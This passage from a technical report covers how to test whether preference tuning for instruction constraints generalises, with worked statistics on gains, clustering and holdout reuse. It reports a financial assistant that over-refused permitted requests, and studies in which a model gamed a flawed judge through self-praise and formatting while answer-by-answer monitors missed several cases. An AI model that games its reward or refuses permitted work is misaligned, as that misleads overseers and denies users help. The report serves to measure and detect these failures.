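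The constraint pairs may not have caused the extra length. When the developers ran DPO on general preference data, answers to a set of general requests grew from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens, also about 1.5 times. Choosing shorter preferred answers only reduced the average to 2,010. The model's quality score on those requests rose by ten points, so longer answers aren't always worse, though a judge biased toward long answers may have contributed to the rise. Constraint pairs can also lengthen answers much more, as in the ordinary DPO run discussed at the start, where answers to IFBench prompts grew almost fourfold. To separate these causes, the team should also track length in the violation-free control, and it can compare the lengths of chosen and rejected answers before training.

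Preference tuning can also make a model refuse too often. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) describes an assistant for financial advisers trained with fine-tuning, then GRPO, then DPO. The rules in the GRPO reward caught plain violations, such as promising a return, but missed subtler ones. In one case, an adviser asked about a client's recent withdrawals. The model reported one, added that the client might be losing confidence in the market, and advised monitoring her emotional state. For the DPO stage, compliance officers compared sampled answers by hand and produced 2,038 preference pairs.

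The first DPO model had an over-refusal rate of 8%. Liu added about 300 pairs in which a helpful answer ranked above an overcautious one and raised β from 0.1 to 0.2, which lowered the rate to 1.5%. Because Liu made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The extra pairs also made helpfulness a scored requirement, so a fair test of the revised model needs permitted requests unlike those in the pairs.

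Liu reports that violations fell from 12% to 0.8%, but the 12% belongs to an older system that the assistant replaced. The paper gives no violation rate for the model just before DPO, so readers can't tell how much compliance the company gained from DPO in exchange for the refusals. Although the study has a single author and uses a private benchmark, it shows the value of counting refusals separately.

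### A higher average with fewer prompts solved

A model's average success on an unscored requirement can also rise while the share of prompts it can solve at all falls. The maths-only RLVR runs by Wei and colleagues reduced that share on IFEval as well as on IFBench. On IFEval, Qwen3-8B-Base's success rate per attempt rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the success rate per attempt rose by 7.9 points and the share of prompts solved at least once fell by 11.4.

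Suppose a model succeeds half the time on each of 100 prompts. Its average is 50%, and with 32 attempts per prompt it will almost certainly solve all 100 at least once. After training, it always succeeds on 60 of the prompts and always fails on the other 40. Its average has risen to 60%, but it can now solve only 60 of the prompts, however often it tries. Wei and colleagues saw a milder version of this shift.

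A user who asks once benefits from the higher average. The next round of training may be harder for the developer, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a prompt if every sampled answer earns the same reward. Wei and colleagues trained a model on constraints first and then on maths. Within 20 steps of the switch, the share of maths prompts with both right and wrong answers fell from 33.6% to 1.6%. DPO on pairs sampled from the current model would have the same problem, because prompts with uniform results yield no pairs.

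Training on constraints also led more maths answers to begin with the final answer instead of the working, and it lowered the chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts. Wei and colleagues then controlled how answers began and found that the opening affected the chance of reaching a correct solution. These results also come from single runs, but how answers begin is easy to record at every checkpoint.

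The team can record the share of prompts solved every time, along with the average and the share solved at least once, to see how far results have moved toward prompts being solved either every time or never.

### Locating the point where the scores part

Once compliance with an unscored requirement has declined, the team needs to know when the decline began. Judging this by eye from a noisy graph is unreliable, and people who want to keep a promising model may place the start too late.

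Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a rule for locating reward hacking. In rubric-based training, a language model judge scores each answer against written criteria. They gave the judge a known flaw by adding half a point whenever an answer contained a certain feature, such as self-praise. They also recorded the score without this bonus, so they could see how much of any improvement in the score came from the flaw.

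At each step, they measured the average gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers that had the feature. They smoothed both series and looked for the first step at which each exceeded its threshold. Any one pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so they used 12 pairs, took the most common step as the onset and reported the earliest and latest steps as the range.

Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO on instruction-following and medical questions, with four flaws for each. The model exploited the flaw in six of the eight runs. Divergence began between step 68 and step 478, so a developer who stopped at step 300 would have missed some of these cases. One run, in which the judge favoured a certain format, had an onset of 301 but a range of 301 to 443. Reporting only the first number would have made the change look much more sudden than it was.

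The timing of exploitation was partly predictable. In the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, Wang, Hao and colleagues measured how often each feature accompanied a successful answer. The model exploited features earlier if they tended to appear in successful answers than if they tended to appear in unsuccessful ones. This held in all six runs, three on each of two datasets, but that is a small sample. Once exploitation began, it grew quickly in five of the six runs, so widely spaced checkpoints can miss the transition.

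The choice of requirement mattered as much as the timing. In the instruction-following run with self-praise, the model's IFBench score fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general answers, rose from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same habits as the flawed training judge. An evaluator who tracked only Arena-Hard would have found no onset, because that score never fell.

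They also tested whether software could find the onset without seeing the clean score. An agent that compared early and late answers was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that judged answers one at a time missed three of the six cases, because self-praise or an odd format can look harmless in a single answer. People who review checkpoints should compare answers to the same prompt from different stages of training.

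None of these runs used DPO, but the rule needs only two scores and a series of checkpoints. Suppose the refund company trains for 300 steps and scores a checkpoint every 50 steps on its 800 development questions. The last column shows the model trained only on the chosen answers.

| Step | Trained constraints met | Correct answers | Average words | Correct answers, chosen-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
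| 0 | 60% | 91% | 85 | 91% |
| 50 | 67% | 91% | 88 | 91% |
| 100 | 73% | 92% | 94 | 92% |
| 150 | 77% | 90% | 108 | 91% |
| 200 | 79% | 88% | 126 | 91% |
| 250 | 80% | 85% | 139 | 91% |
| 300 | 80% | 83% | 150 | 90% |

The team defines the onset as the first checkpoint where compliance is at least ten points above its starting value and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Accuracy must still be down by that amount at the next checkpoint, because a one-point dip is only eight questions and could be due to chance. The onset is step 150 if the required fall is one point, step 200 if it is two or three points, and step 250 if it is five. The team would report step 200, with a range of 150 to 250.

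The version from step 100 has 13 of the 20 points of improvement and loses no accuracy, so it is the obvious one to keep. The team should still confirm the result on the final test questions and the closed part of the list.

The last column shows that accuracy barely changed in the model that learned only from the chosen answers, so imitating those answers probably didn't cause the loss of accuracy. The violation-free control would be misleading here. Its rejected answers are factually wrong, so its training rewards accuracy, which the main model's training never scored.

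## Reading the results together

The four tests produce dozens of numbers per model, and some will look good or bad by chance. Before interpreting them, the team has to work out how precisely each gain was measured.

### From final scores to gains

Take a smaller version of the company's test, with 75 prompts for each of the eight trained and four held-out constraint types. After tuning, the model passes 81% of the 600 measured prompts and 35% of the 300 unmeasured ones. Most of that 46-point difference existed before tuning, when the model passed 62% and 31%. The team should instead compare the gains, which are 19 points on measured constraints and 4 on unmeasured ones. Dividing the second by the first gives a transfer ratio of 0.21.

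The simplest standard error (the typical size of the error from the choice of prompts) treats every answer as independent:

SE = √[ p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n ]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the pass rates before and after tuning, and n is the number of prompts. The standard error is 2.5 points for the measured gain and 3.8 for the unmeasured one. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval for the unmeasured gain is 4 ± 7.5 points, which includes zero. The gap between the gains is 15 points, with a standard error of √(2.5² + 3.8²), or 4.6, and an interval of about 6 to 24. On these figures, tuning helped more with measured constraints, but it is unclear whether it helped with unmeasured ones.

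This formula ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the change on each prompt instead, which removes the noise from some prompts being easier than others. Suppose that, of the 300 unmeasured prompts, 33 passed only after tuning and 21 passed only before. With g for prompts gained and l for prompts lost, the paired standard error is

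SE = √[ g + l − (g − l)²/n ] / n

This gives 2.4 points and an interval of about −1 to 9. If tuning gained 138 of the measured prompts and lost 24, the interval for the gap narrows to about 9 to 21. Pairing requires no extra testing, but the team has to save the result for every prompt, not just the averages.

### Four types are a sample of four

The 300 unmeasured prompts come from only four constraint types, and their results differ a lot:

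| Held-out type | Prompts gained | Prompts lost | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| use W before V | 15 | 5 | +13.3 |
| use W only in the last paragraph | 9 | 5 | +5.3 |
| write every number in words | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| put the currency code before every amount | 4 | 6 | −2.7 |

Without "use W before V", the average gain would be 0.9 points, so the choice of held-out types affects the result at least as much as the choice of prompts. The paired interval is the right one if the company only wants to know about these four constraints, but a claim about unseen constraints in general requires using the constraint type as the unit of analysis.

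Miller's clustered standard error does this by adding up the changes within each type before squaring them. If every type had gained equally, each would have a net gain of three prompts. The actual net gains differ from that by 7, 1, −3 and −5, so

SE = √(7² + 1² + 3² + 5²) / 300 = 3.1 points

Even this is too small when there are few types. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, describe two common adjustments. The first multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of groups, and the second replaces 1.96 with a value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. With four types, the standard error becomes 3.5 points and the multiplier 3.18, so the interval for the unmeasured gain is about −7 to 15. If the eight trained types have gains spread between 7 and 32 points, the same method gives an interval of roughly 4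 to 26 for the gap.

Four types are too few to reach p < 0.05 in a rougher check, a two-sided test based on flipping the signs of the gains. If training had no effect on unseen types, each type's gain would be about as likely to be negative as positive. Four types have 16 possible combinations of signs, so even if all four improved, the p-value couldn't be below 2/16, or 0.125. The test needs at least six types to get below 0.05. The sample plan also asks for a separate interval for each held-out category, though each category has only two types. With two types the t multiplier is 12.7, so those intervals can support claims about the two named constraints but hardly any claim about the category.

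Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of grouping on real evaluations. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school maths problems in which each template produces many variants. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the right score in only 51% of those draws. The usual approximation for how much grouping inflates the variance is

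design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. For the maths templates, ρ was about 0.74. Gains should be less correlated than scores, since a type that is hard before tuning is usually hard afterwards too and subtraction removes that. But with 75 prompts per type, a ρ of just 0.015 is enough to double the variance, which is about what happens in the worked example.

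Another way to get an interval is to resample whole types many times and recalculate the gain each time. This works well with dozens of types, but a smaller sample can miss some of the variation between types, and resampling can't recover it. In Qiu's test with ten templates, the resampled intervals contained the right score 85% of the time. Qiu got coverage between 93% and 98% by estimating ρ from other problems and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. The company could similarly estimate how much gains vary between types from an earlier model's results on a larger set such as IFBench, provided that model had similar training.

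Agent tests need the same treatment, with runs grouped by user task. Yu's study compared the main model with the violation-free control on the 230 test cases that every model completed without a technical error. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of about 20 to 33 points for the gap between the two. Yu resampled whole tasks and got an interval of 11 to 45 points, which is more than twice as wide.

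Small groups also need care when the team reports them individually. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations where they knew the true score. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained that score only 92.5% of the time. If a model passes all of 20 prompts, the interval has zero width. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, which would run from 84% to 100% in this case.

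### Variation between training runs

None of these intervals accounts for random variation between training runs. On the 230 shared cases, the three versions of Yu's main model broke a rule in 6.1%, 10.0% and 6.1% of runs, although only the random seed differed. A trend across models trained only once each can therefore be misleading. Yu's models trained on 28, 56, 73 and 113 pairs had violation rates of 17.3%, 11.8%, 6.2% and 9.2%. The early improvement is large, but the apparent harm from the last 40 pairs is no bigger than the difference between seeds.

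With three seeds, the team averages each type's gain over the seeds, calculates the interval across types, and then adds the uncertainty from the seeds. If the three runs had gains of 1, 4 and 7 points on unmeasured constraints, their average would have a standard error of 1.7 points. Combining this with the standard error of 3.5 points across types would give about √(3.5² + 1.7²), or 3.9. Prompts, types and seeds are separate sources of error, so 300 prompts answered by three models are not 900 independent results.

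It's also worth testing the procedure on a case where the right answer is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison of two samples from the same model. The company can likewise have the starting model answer the test twice. If the analysis shows a clear gain between the two sets of answers, there is a problem with the analysis. For constraints scored by a model judge, the wording of the judge's prompt also affects the results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the variation from such choices doesn't shrink as the number of test items grows, so the team should repeat the scoring with two or three judge prompts.

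### Different starting scores

Measured compliance started at 62% and unmeasured compliance at 31%, so a point may not mean the same thing on both scales. Log-odds offer a second scale:

log-odds = log[ p / (1 − p) ]

The different starting scores don't explain the gap between the gains. On this scale, measured compliance rose from 0.49 to 1.45, a gain of 0.96, while unmeasured compliance rose from −0.80 to −0.62, a gain of 0.18. The ratio of the gains is 0.19, almost the same as before. The gains differ by 0.78, with an interval of about 0.35 to 1.21 if prompts are treated as independent. If unmeasured compliance had also risen by 0.96, it would have reached 54% instead of 35%.

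The choice of scale can matter a great deal in other cases. The Tülu 3 model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained with RLVR gained 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench. The transfer ratio is 1.7 in points, which would mean that training helped more with unseen types than with trained ones, but 0.84 in log-odds. The doubt about loose and strict scoring applies to both figures. When the scale determines which gain is larger, the team shouldn't claim that either one is.

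Log-odds correct only for position on the scale. The ceiling model is still needed to determine whether the model could have learned the held-out types at all.

### How many prompts would settle it

Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of δ at the usual 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / δ²

If each model were tested on different prompts, v would be about 0.44, and detecting a gain of 4 points would take about 2,170 prompts per model. If both models answer the same prompts, v is the variance of the change on a prompt, about 0.18 here, and the number of prompts falls to around 880. Sampling several answers to each prompt can reduce that number further by averaging out randomness in the answers. In Miller's hypothetical example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference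 from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Those 880 prompts are enough only if the claim is limited to the four types. For a claim about unseen types in general, v must also include the variation between types. In the worked example, the variance of the gains across types is about 50 squared points. About 24 of that comes from having only 75 prompts per type, which leaves about 26 for real differences between types. These figures are rough because four types are too few to estimate the variation well.

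On these figures, the team would need about 25 types with 75 prompts each, or 1,875 prompts. It could instead use 72 types with 15 prompts each, which takes only 1,080 prompts but much more work writing checkers. Even with unlimited prompts per type, it would need at least 13 types. With the four it has, the team would be likely to detect only a gain of around 14 or 15 points or larger.

IFBench has 58 constraint types and about five prompts for each, so under the same assumptions it could reliably detect only gains of around seven points or more. DPO's gains in Pyatkin and colleagues' matched comparison were smaller, at 4.5 and 3.8 points. A repeat of the experiment could easily miss a real effect of that size.

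### Patterns and rival explanations

Once the team knows which gains are reliable, it can compare them with the results of the other tests. Each pattern in this table supports one interpretation but could also have another explanation.

| Pattern | Reading it supports | Main rival explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured and unmeasured gains both hold under changed checkers | compliance transfers | leakage of the held-out constraints into training | repeat on new types that the chosen and rejected training answers obey equally often |
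| The measured gain shrinks under a changed checker | the model learned a shortcut | the changed checker rejects compliant answers | blind human ratings of the disputed outputs from both models |
| Held-out types stay flat and audits are clean | the model learned only the trained types | the held-out types are too hard, or scores were already near the top | train the ceiling model on the held-out types |
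| Violations fall and permitted actions fall | avoidance | the checker counts requested actions as violations, or unwanted ones as permitted | matched permitted and forbidden versions of the same action, with labels confirmed by people |
| All compliance scores rise and answer quality falls | the model neglects the task to meet constraints | the judge penalizes features the user asked for | blind human ratings, with the constraint shown, on prompts where both models comply |

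The test that distinguishes the two explanations should come before any retraining, because they need different fixes. If the agent avoids payments, it needs more examples of permitted ones, but if the checker rejects requested payments, it would reject those examples too.

A flat result is evidence against transfer only if the ceiling model improves. "Flat" also needs a definition, because a wide interval around zero is not evidence of no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence bounds fixed in advance. The company might count a gain between −5 and 5 points as no practical change. It could then report a flat result only if the whole interval lies within those bounds. The worked example's interval of −7 to 15 extends beyond both bounds, so the company could not report that result as flat.

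Low quality scores after training can be hard to interpret if the starting model has no score. Pyatkin and colleagues also ran RLVR on a Qwen2.5 base model, which hadn't been trained to chat. It reached 53.7% on IFBench, eight points above the model they trained from the chat version, but scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3% on the school maths problems in GSM8K. Training on constraints may have damaged the model, or the model may never have been able to do these tasks in a chat format. They had no scores from before training because the base model lacked a chat template. Giving the same base model ordinary chat training, with and without the constraint stage, would separate the two explanations.

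A team that checks many types, checkers and unscored requirements will also find some patterns by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, corrects for every comparison the team ran, including those the team doesn't want to report. One of its options is Holm's method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. The team should reserve this correction for its main claims and treat other patterns as leads to follow up.

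Now suppose the company has the following results for the model in the worked example:

- The measured gain falls from 19 points to 17 under the changed checkers.
- Audits find that 3% of passes are false both before and after tuning.
- Correct answers, length and permitted help are unchanged.
- The ceiling model gains 24 points on the held-out types.
- The violation-free control gains 5 points on measured constraints and 3 on unmeasured ones.

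These results fit the pattern in which scores on the held-out types stay flat and the audits are clean, though "flat" is only provisional here. The improvement on the eight trained types is real, and 14 of its 19 points appear only when the rejected answers contain violations. The held-out types are learnable. Compared with the control, the gain on unmeasured constraints is one point, and the transfer ratio falls from 0.21 to 1/14, or 0.07.

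The company can claim that the assistant follows the eight trained constraints better. It can't claim transfer under its plan, which required a gain of at least five points over the control. It also can't claim that preference tuning fails to transfer, because results from only four constraint types don't rule out a gain that would matter to customers. If the question is worth more money, the company should spend it on testing new constraint types, since more prompts for the existing four would hardly narrow the interval.

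### When a narrow gain is enough

The strongest objection to testing for transfer is that nobody promised a general ability to follow instructions. The company tuned the assistant because customers complained about word limits and missing keywords, and the assistant now gets those right more often. In some settings, this objection is correct. If software sends the assistant every request and always uses the same eight constraint types, performance on other types is irrelevant. The company would still need the changed checkers, the audits and the unscored requirements, because a shortcut or a worse answer harms the user even when the constraint was in training.

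The objection holds only if the constraints in deployment are the ones the company measured, and that is something it can check. It can take a random sample of real requests, list the constraints in them and calculate the share w that belongs to a trained type. The expected gain per constraint is then roughly

19w + 4(1 − w)

If 90% of the constraints belong to trained types, the gain is 17.5 points, close to the headline figure. If only 30% do, the gain is 8.5 points, and even that relies on the uncertain 4-point gain for untrained types. Open-ended chat is probably closer to the 30% case, and programs can't check many of its constraints, such as tone. Applying the 4-point figure from currency codes to those constraints would be a guess.

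Users also combine constraints. If a request contains one trained and one untrained constraint, and the model meets each independently, the chance of meeting both rises from 19% (0.62 × 0.31) to 28% (0.81 × 0.35). A narrow gain helps with these requests, but about seven in ten still fail.

An average can also hide failures on the constraint that matters most. "Pay only people the user named" might account for one constraint in a thousand, yet one violation could cost more than every missed word limit in a year. The company should test a rule like that directly rather than rely on transfer, and if possible enforce it in the software that makes the payment.

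Requests also change over time, so the company needs to measure w again when it adds a product or a new group of customers. A narrow gain is a good result as long as the company describes it as narrow and doesn't change "follows our eight constraints" to "follows instructions" in the product description.

### Retesting without tuning to the held-out set

After a disappointing result, the team will want to change the training and test again. Suppose it tries ten recipes that have no effect on unseen constraints, and the estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 3.5 points. On average, the best of the ten will still appear to gain about five points.

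Correcting for ten comparisons is enough when the team fixed all ten recipes in advance, but not when each recipe depends on the last result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a method for the second case, called Thresholdout. The analyst works freely on one dataset and submits each finding to a program that checks it against a second, hidden dataset. If the finding is about the same on both, the program only confirms that. Otherwise, it returns the hidden dataset's figure with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. The analyst learns so little about the hidden data that it is hard to tailor a finding to that data.

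Thresholdout doesn't fit a transfer test well. Its guarantees assume that both datasets are independent draws from the same source, but trained and held-out constraint types differ on purpose. The guarantees also become useful only with far more data than a few constraint types provide. The underlying idea still helps, because Dwork and colleagues also show that an analyst who has received k yes-or-no answers can have been led to at most 2^k different analyses. The risk of a false finding is therefore at most 2^k times the risk for a single fixed analysis, or eight times after three verdicts.

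The company can improve on that by agreeing to stop at the first success. Then each retest can follow only one sequence of results, in which every earlier model failed, so it's enough to divide the 5% risk by the number of planned tests. With three tests, each needs a p-value below about 0.017, which under the sign-flipping test requires at least seven held-out types, all moving in the same direction.

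For this to work, someone outside the training team has to run the test and report only "pass" or "fail". The training team can't see scores by type or read the outputs, because a remark like "it keeps writing the currency after the amount" reveals far more than one yes-or-no answer. The team has to diagnose a failure by leaving each trained type out of training in turn and testing on that one. It can reuse these development types as often as it likes. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends a similar division, in which scientists form hypotheses on an exploration set and confirm them on a separate set before publication.

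Sometimes the team needs to read the failures anyway, especially if they could harm customers. It should then treat those constraint types as used up, replace them with new ones from the private reserve, and test both the old and the new model on the replacements. It's best to choose the replacements at random, because people who have just read the failures will tend to pick types they expect the new model to handle.

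The most natural fix for a failure is to add the failed constraint to the training data. If the assistant ignores "write every number in words", a few hundred new preference pairs will probably help. That constraint then counts as measured, so the next transfer test needs a new unmeasured constraint.
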